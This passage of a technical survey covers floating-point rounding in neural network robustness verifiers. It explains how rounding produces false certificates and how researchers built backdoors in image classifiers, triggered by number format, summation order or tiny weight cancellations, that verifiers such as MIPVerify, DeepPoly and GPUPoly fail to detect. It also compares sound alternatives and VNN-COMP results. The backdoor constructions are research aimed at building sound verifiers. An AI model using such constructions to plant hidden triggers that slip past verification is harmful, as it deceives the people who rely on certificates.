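They then used this neuron as a switch inside an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the switch changes every prediction to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so a perturbation of radius 0.1 can always trigger the switch, and no image is robust. The correct adversarial error is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the switch.

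A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also replaced it with a product of smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, the weights average only about 6.5. MIPVerify still missed the problem in more than 90% of these networks when the product ω was 2⁵⁴, and in all of them when ω was larger.

Tests with the same backdoor give some evidence of what interval coefficients achieve. In a preliminary run, RefinePoly, which tightens DeepPoly's bounds with a solver, wrongly certified 33 of 980 images. Szász and colleagues later tested DeepPoly without the solver, and it certified none of the 100 images they tried, while RefinePoly failed again. RefinePoly's failure is consistent with ERAN's stated exception for solvers. However, β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, stores ordinary coefficients and also detected the backdoor when run in float64, so these results don't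 show that intervals were necessary.

Zombori and colleagues propose a computationally light defence against this attack. They randomly change every weight by up to one part in a billion, which does not affect accuracy but stops the two large weights from cancelling. This permanently disables the backdoor about half the time. In a network where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify then detected it for 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

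### Rounding in the network

The networks that Zombori and colleagues attacked had weights chosen to cause trouble. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, instead attacked MIPVerify on networks trained for robustness in the usual way. Their search has three steps:

1. They darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by a further 10⁻⁷ or less would lose the certificate.
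2. They use MIPVerify to find an image in the ball where the margin is as small as possible.
3. They make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image, keeping those that lower the executed network's margin, until the class changes or the search runs out of attempts.

The third step works because, at this scale, accumulated rounding errors make the network's output fluctuate almost at random. Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five float32 convolution implementations and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases.

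| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm transforms the image and the filter so that it needs fewer multiplications, but it has larger rounding errors. It accounts for 32 of the 82 failures.

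The search first moves each image to the edge of what MIPVerify will certify, so these counts are not a failure rate for ordinary images. They also don't separate the two sources of error, since MIPVerify's solver rounds too.

Murray removed this ambiguity by attacking a certifier that computes in exact rational arithmetic, so any false certificate must come from the network's execution. The certifier, by Tobler and colleagues, bounds how fast each margin can change as the input moves, and certifies an image if every margin exceeds its bound times the radius. Because the bound is conservative, it was unclear whether rounding could produce a false certificate.

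Murray first searched among all float32 inputs and stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each of three naturally trained models. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any perturbation of practical interest. When the networks ran in float16, the radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³.

A second search covered the cases that matter to a user. For every test image certified at the model's standard radius, Murray looked within that radius for another image with 8-bit pixel values that the float32 network classifies differently. The search found none for the naturally trained models. The search is heuristic, so it can't prove that none exist, but most test images pass with a margin much larger than the rounding errors.

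The result changes if an adversary chooses the biases. Murray added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, and biases don't affect the certifier's bound on how fast the margins change. But in float32, the output layer adds up much larger numbers, and the resulting errors, which are about a million times larger than before, remain after the subtraction.

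| Model | Euclidean radius | Added bias | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

All three models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the MNIST model fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The counts are lower bounds, since the search can miss counterexamples. A user who trains a network normally and deploys it in float32 therefore faces little risk from execution rounding at these radii. But users can't assume this about a network they receive from someone else, because the certifier gives almost the same results for the original and altered models.

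### Why bounding the exact result is not enough

Directed rounding ensures that an interval contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that it can still exclude the result that the deployed network computes. Their example is the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in float64, where the representable numbers just above 2⁵³ are two apart. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares the possible orders:

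| Order | Executed result, rounded to nearest | Exact result | Verifier's interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

Suppose a verifier and a network both add 2⁵³ and an even number of ones in double precision, but in different orders. The verifier adds the ones together first, so every step is exact and its interval has zero width. The network starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones one at a time, so it loses each of them to rounding and returns 2⁵³. The verifier's interval contains the exact sum but not the network's output.

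Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the interval contains the network's computed result if the verifier and the network add the same numbers in the same order and format. Szász and colleagues conclude that interval propagation can be sound for a deterministic machine if it follows the machine's order of operations and rounding rules exactly.

This is difficult in practice because parallel hardware may use many orders. A verifier could get a valid lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest result, but no simple rule finds that order. For example, adding the largest numbers first does not give the smallest result for 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25. Each addition of 1.25 rounds up to an increase of 2, for a total of 2⁵³ + 6. Adding the small numbers first gives 3.75, and the final sum rounds to 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the smallest result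 is NP-hard in general, as is a similar problem about minimising the worst-case error.

Wider intervals don't solve the problem unless the extra width grows with the number of terms. DeepZ uses Miné's error terms, which widen the interval at every addition in proportion to the numbers added. Szász and colleagues give a counterexample that sums nine ones and 2⁵³. If the verifier adds the ones first, its lower bound before widening is 2⁵³ + 8. The error term for 2⁵³ is 2 and the remaining terms are tiny, so the widened bound is still above 2⁵³, which is what a network returns if it adds 2⁵³ first. Miné's original analysis doesn't have this problem because it follows the order of operations in the program it analyzes.

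### Backdoors triggered by hardware and software

Szász and colleagues turned these examples into backdoors. Each contains a neuron whose value depends on the number format or the order of addition, not on the input image. This value determines whether the classifier works normally or changes its predictions. In the three order-based detectors below, ω is 2²⁴ for float32 and 2⁵³ for float64.

| Detector | Sum | Result from left to right | Exact result |
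| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order1 | Four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four copies of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | 15 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then ω, then −ω | 2 | 2 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω, then −ω | 512 | 512 |

The classifier works normally when the machine adds from left to right. Order1 triggers the backdoor if the sum isn't 0, while Order2 and Order3 trigger it if the sum is 0. A fourth detector uses 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to distinguish float32 from float64.

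The backdoors worked on ordinary software. Szász and colleagues ran each order-based network in eight settings, covering every combination of PyTorch or the Julia library Flux, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Accuracy was 98.11% when the backdoor was off and 0.11% when it was on. Order1's backdoor was on in five of the eight settings. In PyTorch on a GPU, changing the batch size from one to ten switched it off. Order2's backdoor was on in one setting and Order3's in none, because very few orders trigger it.

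They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. "Found" means that the verifier certified none of them.

| Verifiers | Number format | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly, RefineZono | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |

Szász and colleagues conclude that none of the verifiers is sound for deployed networks, but some failures are more serious than others. DeepPoly and DeepZ ran in float64, and the format backdoor was active only in float32, so it invalidates their certificates only if a user applies them to a float32 network. One setup of β-CROWN ran in float32 and missed a backdoor that was active in float64. The detector's float64 output equals its value in exact arithmetic, so this run was apparently unsound even in real arithmetic.

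The success of DeepPoly and DeepZ on Order2 isn't a guarantee either. Szász and colleagues attribute it to wider intervals, or to an order of addition that happened to cover the right value. Order3 is a counterexample to any claim to cover all orders of addition, but not to a certificate restricted to the eight settings they tried. They argue that Order3 should count anyway, because a user can rarely list the orders a complex system might use.

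### Testing GPUPoly's any-order claim

Müller and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write that GPUPoly captures all results possible under different rounding modes and execution orders, citing Miné for the method. The source code also has a comment that the user may evaluate the network "in any order for additions". Szász and colleagues reject the corresponding claim in ERAN's manual, but didn't test GPUPoly.

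The multiply-add that Murray prints makes it possible to check the claim by hand. The following results are calculations on that code, not a run of GPUPoly. Take eleven products in float64, ten equal to 1 and one equal to 2⁵³, and suppose the verifier adds the ones first:

1. GPUPoly pushes each 1 down to 1 − 2⁻⁵³. The ten together give a lower total just under 10.
2. It pushes 2⁵³ down to 2⁵³ − 1.
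3. The sum of the two is just under 2⁵³ + 9, which rounds down to 2⁵³ + 8.

A network that adds 2⁵³ first loses every 1 and returns 2⁵³, which is 8 below GPUPoly's lower bound.

| | Ones first | 2⁵³ first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact sum | 2⁵³ + 10 | 2⁵³ + 10 |
| Network, rounding to nearest | 2⁵³ + 10 | 2⁵³ |
| GPUPoly's multiply-add | [2⁵³ + 8, 2⁵³ + 14] | [2⁵³ − 1, 2⁵³ + 22] |

Only the second interval contains both of the network's results. GPUPoly widens the interval only for rounding caused by its own order of addition, and adding the ones first causes very little rounding.

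The standard any-order bound, γₙ times the sum of the absolute values, avoids this problem because it grows with the number of terms. For these eleven terms it is about 11, so the result must lie between about 2⁵³ − 1 and 2⁵³ + 21, which includes 2⁵³. GPUPoly's push on the largest product lowers the interval's bound by only 1. For a sum of 512 terms, the any-order bound allows about 512 unit roundoffs per product, while GPUPoly's push still allows only one or two.

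Other parts of GPUPoly could in principle make up the difference, but Murray read the source code and found no other allowance. A coefficient that passes through several layers receives several pushes, but more ones can outweigh them. With 512 ones, the lower bound would still be about 400 above 2⁵³ after a hundred pushes.

Müller and colleagues' description of the method includes no proof of the any-order claim. The calculation contradicts it and supports Szász and colleagues.

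### The same order can also fail

The calculation so far covers one weighted sum. In a network with more than one layer, GPUPoly's interval can exclude the result the network actually computes, even if the network adds in the usual order, from left to right.

Suppose every input is fixed at 1. Hidden neuron A computes 2⁵³x₀ + x₁ + … + x₁₀₀, hidden neuron B computes 2⁵³x₀, and the output is A − B. Both neurons are positive, so their ReLUs have no effect. The exact output is 100. In float64, adding from left to right rounds away every 1, so A evaluates to 2⁵³. B also evaluates to 2⁵³, so the output is 0.

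Back-substitution combines the weights before it uses the inputs. The two coefficients of x₀ cancel except for the pushes, which leave the interval [−3, 3]. GPUPoly then adds the other hundred terms, which are now large compared with the rest of the sum, and gets a lower bound of about 97. Pushes at the ReLU step would lower this by only a few units. GPUPoly also bounds the output directly from the ranges of A and B. That looser bound would include 0, but GPUPoly keeps the tighter result.

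Murray's explanation of why GPUPoly can cover additions depends on the analysis performing the same additions as the network. Here, the network rounds A before subtracting B, while GPUPoly cancels the large terms first. This cancellation makes back-substitution precise, but it also removes the large numbers that caused the network's rounding error.

Jia and Rinard exploited a similar mismatch in CROWN. If the ReLUs in several layers are always on, those layers are equivalent to a single layer in exact arithmetic, so verifiers merge their weights. Jia and Rinard chose random weights and set the biases so that CROWN could prove a particular neuron always off. When the network ran, rounding switched the neuron on for some inputs and changed the predicted class. They found such inputs for all five implementations of convolution. The darkened images that fooled MIPVerify on the ordinary MNIST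 network had not fooled CROWN, because its bounds were too loose to certify any of them.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain numbers as large as 2⁵³. In Murray's float64 tests, removing the push changed no verdict, which suggests that float64 rounding errors were far smaller than almost all margins. In float32, the same examples work with 2²⁴, about 17 million, which is closer to practical sizes. Murray's altered models already used biases of up to 4 million.

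### Fused operations and special kernels

A kernel is the routine that carries out an operation such as a matrix product on particular hardware. Even when the number format and order of addition are known, a kernel may round at different points than the verifier assumes.

A fused multiply-add rounds only once, after the addition. GPUPoly's bounds still cover the fused result within a single sum, provided the terms are added in the same order, because GPUPoly widens each product interval to contain the exact product and then rounds the total outwards.

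Winograd convolution is harder to cover because it combines pixels with one another and filter weights with one another before multiplying, so an error bound based on the original products may not apply. Jia and Rinard warn that such algorithms, or accelerators that use bfloat16, would invalidate interval-based guarantees unless the verifier's analysis changes. They recommend specifying which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

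Some software also replaces results very close to zero with zero, which is faster than handling them accurately. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and float64, with no supported way to turn it off. In float32, the error can approach 2⁻¹²⁶, while GPUPoly moves bounds near zero outward by only 2⁻¹⁴⁹. The gap is too small to matter for most networks, but a formal guarantee has to account for it. Murray enlarges the absolute-error terms in the theory behind a separate certifier to cover this behaviour, but leaves fused operators and hardware-specific kernels to future work.

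The table compares the guarantees. The third row summarises the calculations above, and the last row assumes that a verifier applies the any-order bound to every sum the network computes.

| Guarantee | Verifier rounding | Number format | Summation order | Fused or hardware-specific kernels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-arithmetic soundness, as in DeepPoly | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
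| GPUPoly, as Müller and colleagues describe it | Covered | The format of the analysis | Every order | No specific claim |
| GPUPoly, by calculation | Covered | Not guaranteed, even in the same format | Not guaranteed | Fused multiply-add within one sum, in the same order |
| Intervals that repeat the network's own operations | Covered | One stated format | One known order | Only if the verifier models the kernel |
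| Any-order bound on every sum | Needs separate treatment | One stated format | Every order | Fused multiply-add, but not Winograd |

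## Cheaper ways to account for rounding

GPUPoly allows for rounding at every multiply-add. Midpoint-radius products would reduce the computation needed for each allowance. A verifier can also make far fewer allowances, either by subtracting a single one from the final margin or by searching with ordinary arithmetic and checking only the proofs it finds. Other methods avoid rounding or analyse the floating-point program itself, mostly on much smaller networks.

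### One allowance for each margin

Murray's certifier builds on the exact-arithmetic certifier from the false-certificate experiments. That certifier certifies an input at radius ε if its margin over every rival class exceeds Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the exact margin can change with Euclidean distance. The certifier gets L by multiplying the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

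The executed network has no such constant, since two inputs can be almost identical and rounding can still push their outputs a fixed distance apart. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and separately bounds the gap between the exact and executed margins. Let E_ctr bound this gap at the original input x, and let E_ball bound it at every input in the ball. The proof has three steps:

1. The executed margin at any x′ in the ball is at least the exact margin at x′ minus E_ball.
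2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus Lε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the executed margin at x minus E_ctr.

The certifier runs the network once on x and issues a certificate if, for every rival class,

executed margin − Lε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0.

To find the two error bounds, it works forwards through the layers. Suppose the exact and executed inputs to a layer differ by at most D, and the exact input has length at most r anywhere in the ball. Apart from small terms for biases and results near zero, the gap after the layer is at most

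(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)D + κ‖|W|‖r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights and κ is about (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs. The first term carries the existing gap forward, and the second adds the layer's own rounding. The certifier also checks that no number can overflow, since the error formula would then fail.

κ comes from the any-order bound γₙ, so the allowance covers every order of summation, which GPUPoly's intervals do not. Murray's computer-checked proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq, fixes a sequential order, but the underlying bound does not depend on it.

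#### Why the allowance stays small

In this method, errors add up from layer to layer relative to the perturbation, whereas the earlier estimate for GPUPoly multiplied them by about √n at each layer. To see this, leave out the biases and the small κD term, and write q for the ratio ‖|W|‖/‖W‖. Both the gap and Lε grow with the product of the spectral norms, so that product cancels when one is divided by the other:

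E_ball/(Lε) ≈ (r₀/ε) × (the sum of κq over all layers),

where r₀ is the length of the input vector plus ε. For eight float32 layers with 128 inputs each and q = 5, the sum is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If r₀ is 35 times ε, E_ball is about 1% of Lε. E_ctr is nearly the same size, so rounding adds about 2% to what the margin must exceed.

### Certificates lost and recovered

Murray tested the certifier on the five image classifiers used for GPUPoly and on HIGGS, a particle-physics task with 28 measurements per input and 500,000 test inputs. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for float32 execution, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

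| Network | No rounding allowance | Worst-case allowance | Points lost | Allowance tightened by measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 0.2 | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 1.5 | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 27.2 | 32.95% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17% | 85.01% | 1.2 | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75% | 74.06% | 3.7 | 76.24% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 6.1 | 81.62% |

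The CIFAR-10 network again loses far more than the EMNIST-ByClass network, though both have the same hidden layers. On average, the rounding allowance is 1.09 times Lε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST-ByClass. The ratio r₀/ε is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST-ByClass, which accounts for about a sixfold difference in the formula above. CIFAR-10's larger images also make κ larger in the first layer.

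The last column uses a float64 run of the same network. At the input x being certified, the certifier measures the difference between the float32 and float64 values in the last hidden layer, then adds the float64 run's worst-case error, which is tiny. This sum replaces the worst-case gap at x. The certifier can't measure every point in the ball, so it takes the size of each layer's values at x from the float64 run and adds the most that a perturbation could change them. The resulting bound on those values gives a smaller r than the worst case does.

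Measuring rounding errors recovered 52% to 79% of the lost certificates on these networks. Unlike the sampled error limits that Yao and colleagues used, this doesn't rely on one input's errors resembling another's.

Width had a modest effect. On HIGGS networks with five hidden layers, the worst-case allowance caused a loss of 0.4 percentage points at width 128 and 5.9 at width 1,024. Measurement reduced the loss to at most 1.4 points. The allowance caused no loss on any network at float64, while the certifier did not certify anything at float16.

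#### Speed and the choice of norm

On a laptop CPU, the certifier took 2 to 16 ms per input for the image classifiers, depending on the network and on whether it used measurements. Computing the spectral norms, which is done once per network, took another 5 to 91 seconds for the image classifiers and 192 seconds for the widest HIGGS network. Including that time, averaged over the test set, the slowest mode was 11 to 26 times as fast as Murray's modified GPUPoly on an A10 GPU.

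The two verifiers don't certify the same thing. GPUPoly's L∞ balls fitted inside Murray's Euclidean ones, so GPUPoly had fewer perturbations to rule out.

A user who needs an L∞ certificate must convert in the opposite direction. A Euclidean ball must have radius √3072/255, or about 0.22, to cover a change of 1/255 in every CIFAR-10 pixel value. Murray's CIFAR-10 radius was smaller, at 0.141, and rounding already eliminated most of the certifier's certificates at that radius.

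The method also depends on training that limits a network's Lipschitz constant. Without such training, Lε could easily exceed every margin. All six networks were trained this way, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 57.7% of test images correctly. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks, although Murray expects the theory to cover convolutions.

The first step of the proof doesn't involve a Lipschitz constant, so other verifiers could use it. A verifier that is sound for real arithmetic could also cover execution rounding by proving that the exact margin exceeds E_ball instead of zero. For an L∞ ball with n inputs, r₀ would be the length of x plus ε√n. GPUPoly could then run in float64, where it loses almost no certificates by using intervals, and subtract an allowance for float32 rounding at the end. Murray doesn't test this combination, which would still need spectral norms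 small enough to keep E_ball below the margins.

### Exact rational arithmetic

A verifier that computes with fractions makes no rounding errors of its own. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) took this approach in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, which describes the certifier that Murray later extended. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that the code meets its specification.

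The certifier spends most of its time bounding the spectral norms, using a method called Gram iteration. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. After k rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than that matrix's spectral norm. Taking k more square roots undoes the squaring and shrinks the overestimate. Exact fractions would gain digits at every multiplication, so the certifier cuts each entry to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error.

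| Network | Time to bound the norms | Verified robust accuracy | Difference from an unverified floating-point certifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 17 minutes | 95.40% | −0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST | 20 minutes | 79.54% | −0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 35.95% | −0.22 points |

After this computation, each output took about 8 ms to certify. These certificates have real-arithmetic soundness only.

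Murray avoided most of the computing time by running the matrix products in float64 and adding a proven bound on their rounding errors. The CIFAR-10 norms then took 19.5 seconds and matched the exact-rational bounds to within a few parts in 10¹¹, so using exact fractions evidently adds almost no precision here. Some of the speedup comes from a faster laptop and from choosing the smaller of MᵀM and MMᵀ.

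The formal proof was also useful because rounding caused only one of the three flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the earlier, unverified certifier. Another was a programming error in the code that estimates Lipschitz constants. With suitably chosen weights, this error made the certifier report 98.42% verified robust accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. Interval coefficients would not have prevented it.

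### Search first, check afterwards

A verifier can use ordinary arithmetic while it searches for a proof, as long as the finished proof passes a sound check. Rounding errors during the search can waste time or make the verifier miss a proof, but they can't produce a false certificate. The verifier doesn't need to check inputs for which it found no proof, or steps it abandoned during the search.

The saving depends on how much searching the verifier does. Suppose a sound pass takes eight times as long as an ordinary one. If α,β-CROWN makes 100 ordinary passes to adjust the slopes of its ReLU bounds, it can recheck the final slopes with one sound pass, which adds 8% to the running time. A verifier like GPUPoly makes only one main pass per input, so it has less to gain:

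| Inputs certified, out of 100 | Sound pass on every input | Ordinary pass, then recheck successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 800 units | 420 units |
| 97 | 800 units | 876 units |

Rechecking can therefore cost more than sound arithmetic throughout if nearly every input passes.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts (2026)* applies the idea to models that process long sequences. It computes its bounds in float64 without directed rounding, then uses directed rounding to recheck the certificates listed for one theorem. The recheck relies on a measured but unproved limit on the errors of five library functions, and many of the other results were not rechecked.

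#### Checking a search tree

Verifiers that split a problem into cases produce a tree of subproblems. To prove robustness, they must show that no subproblem contains a counterexample. *PICID* (2025), a verifier based on an earlier one called Marabou, records each such argument as a weighted sum of the network's equations. In one example, the sum is

i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + a₁ − a₂ + o = 0.

In this subproblem, i₁ is at most 1, a₁ is at most 0, o is at most −2, and the other three variables are at least 0. The left side is therefore at most 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 and can't equal zero, so the subproblem contains no counterexample.

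Finding suitable weights may require a linear programming solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. PICID uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic to convert the weights into proof steps, then passes the proof to an independent checker, Carcara. If a set of weights fails an initial test, PICID marks that step as unproved and leaves it to a more reliable solver.

The checker must itself be sound. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. It describes a separate checker written in Imandra, a language that supports formal proof. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises bound propagation and certificate checking in the proof assistant Lean.

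Proof size can be a larger obstacle than exact arithmetic. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (2025)*, the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification (2025)* removes facts that a proof doesn't need. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

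#### Correcting linear-programming bounds

Verifiers that rely on linear programming can recheck their results with little computation by using the repair described earlier. Neumaier and Shcherbina published a correction of this kind in 2004. It needs one product with the constraint matrix. When the constraints encode a dense network, most of the matrix's nonzero entries are weights, so the product takes about as many operations as running the network once, plus the overhead of interval arithmetic.

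*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming (2024)* explains that the tightness of the corrected bound depends on the ranges of the variables. If the correction involves a variable with an infinite range, the bound becomes minus infinity. Neural network verifiers can avoid this because bound propagation gives every neuron a finite range. If the corrected bound is too loose, an exact linear programming solver can settle the case, but this option takes the most computation.

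*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0 (2025)* describes a general mixed-integer solver with an exact mode. When it discards a subproblem, it can use directed rounding to combine the constraints into a new one that holds in exact arithmetic. A solver like this could remove ERAN's exception for mixed-integer programming, though it would probably take longer to run.

### Networks that compute with integers

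Rounding in the network is easier to analyse if the network uses integers. Integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order if the registers are wide enough. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) studies networks that store weights and neuron values as short integers. Each layer computes an exact sum, then rounds it by a fixed rule that the verifier can reproduce bit for bit.

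However, the search problem becomes harder. Each activation function now has many small steps instead of ReLU's two straight pieces, which makes linear programming inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verification is PSPACE-hard for properties written in a language of bit operations, while the usual problem for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic is NP-complete. The bit-operation language can express more than ordinary robustness, so the proof doesn't show how hard it is to verify robustness alone.

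They tested 6-bit networks with 52,650 parameters, using a solver for logical formulas over bits. The table gives the share of cases the solver settled, either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample. The radius is in integer steps.

| Radius | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100.0% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 40.9% |

The median time was 5 seconds on MNIST and 4 seconds on Fashion MNIST, excluding timeouts. Much of the success came from a preliminary interval analysis. Without it, the solver settled 107 MNIST cases instead of 318.

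A user can benefit only by deploying the integer network, because proofs about it do not apply to the original floating-point network. Properties proved for the original also may not hold after conversion to integers.

### Analysing the floating-point program

FMIPVerify, a verifier from 2024, keeps the floating-point network but replaces each rounded operation with an interval of real numbers that contains its result. It passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Murray notes that FMIPVerify's tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. The solver's rounding would still need a check like those above.

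General software verifiers can go further by analysing the network as a C program, including its number format, order of operations and activation functions. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the right answer for each program in advance, either from how they built it or from exhaustive testing.

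On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. For most programs they gave no verdict. None could reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh, in case the missing definitions were the problem, made little difference. These tools model the deployed program most closely, but their verdicts are currently less trustworthy than those of a simpler method with a proven error bound.

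### Sound search on a GPU

JET, the solver that Tsao and Talbot presented in July 2026, uses interval arithmetic with directed rounding throughout its search. It starts with the whole range of allowed inputs and narrows each neuron's range by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. If this doesn't give an answer, JET splits the widest input range in half and tries again on each half. It doesn't need a mixed-integer solver, so it avoids that source of error.

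Tsao and Talbot ran JET on nine networks from a competition benchmark, each with a single hidden layer, and allowed five minutes per network. JET found two counterexamples and ran out of time on the other seven networks, so it gave no wrong answers but proved no network safe. Splitting inputs also scales badly, since halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

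Mistakes by other verifiers show why a sound search might be worthwhile. With its built-in attacks switched off, α,β-CROWN on a CPU reported two networks as safe, but JET, Marabou and another verifier, NeuralSAT, all found counterexamples for both. The GPU version of PyRAT made the same two mistakes. PyRAT's sound CPU version made none, but it settled only one of the nine cases, partly because it had to keep switching the processor's rounding mode. Tsao and Talbot attribute the mistakes to floating-point errors, although their tests don't rule out other bugs. In the competition, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers on this benchmark.

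### Network sizes and guarantees

The table compares the methods by the largest network each was tested on. The weight counts in the first two rows are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Method | What the certificate covers | Largest network | Cost or result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murray's certifier | Float32 execution in any summation order, Euclidean balls | 4.2 million weights | 4 to 14 ms per input, after 192 seconds for the norms |
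| Exact rational certifier | The network in exact arithmetic, Euclidean balls | 1.8 million weights | 8 ms per output, after 19 hours for the norms |
| Software verifiers | The C program as written | 170,000 parameters | 11% correct and 3% incorrect verdicts across all programs |
| Integer-network verifier | The integer network, bit for bit | 52,650 parameters | 41% to 100% of cases settled, depending on dataset and radius |
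| FMIPVerify | Floating-point execution | Networks for 7 × 7 images | About a tenth the size of Murray's networks |
| JET | The network in exact arithmetic | One hidden layer | Two of nine cases settled |

In February 2026, Szász announced two further verifiers that address the summation-order problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and described them as the only ones able to bound the backdoors that depend on number format or summation order. The work was then still being prepared for publication, and the announcement included no network sizes, running times or numbers of solved cases.

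## The case for paying and the case against

Tsao and Talbot observe that many efficient verifiers claim to be sound, but few handle floating-point arithmetic rigorously. The two verifiers that led the 2026 competition do not claim to account for rounding throughout. The risk to users depends on the network, who supplied it and what the certificate is for.

### What developers claim

Thirteen tools entered VNN-COMP in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes each team's description of its own tool, and only PyRAT's team claims floating-point soundness. The table lists the top six tools, with their results on the main set of benchmarks, and adds ERAN for comparison.

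| Verifier | Place | Developers' statement about rounding | Properties proved | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | None | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | Floating-point sound on CPU | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | None | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | None | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | None | 878 | 1 |
| ERAN | Did not enter | Sound, except for its linear and mixed-integer solver | — | — |

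A missing statement doesn't prove that a tool ignores rounding, but Ladner and colleagues write that many verification algorithms implicitly assume real arithmetic.

PyRAT's soundness claim has become narrower. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, the PyRAT team made the claim without qualification. In 2026 the team limited it to CPUs but switched to a GPU machine. That machine also has a CPU, so PyRAT may still have run soundly on some problems.

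ERAN's exception also matters in practice, because the ETH Zurich SRI Lab credits RefinePoly, one of the affected analyses, with state-of-the-art precision.

### How the competition treats numerical error

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. Since 2025 the organisers have given no bonus for speed. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample; otherwise the organisers accept the proof. A tool that issues a false certificate therefore loses points only if another entrant finds a counterexample that works on the organisers' machine.

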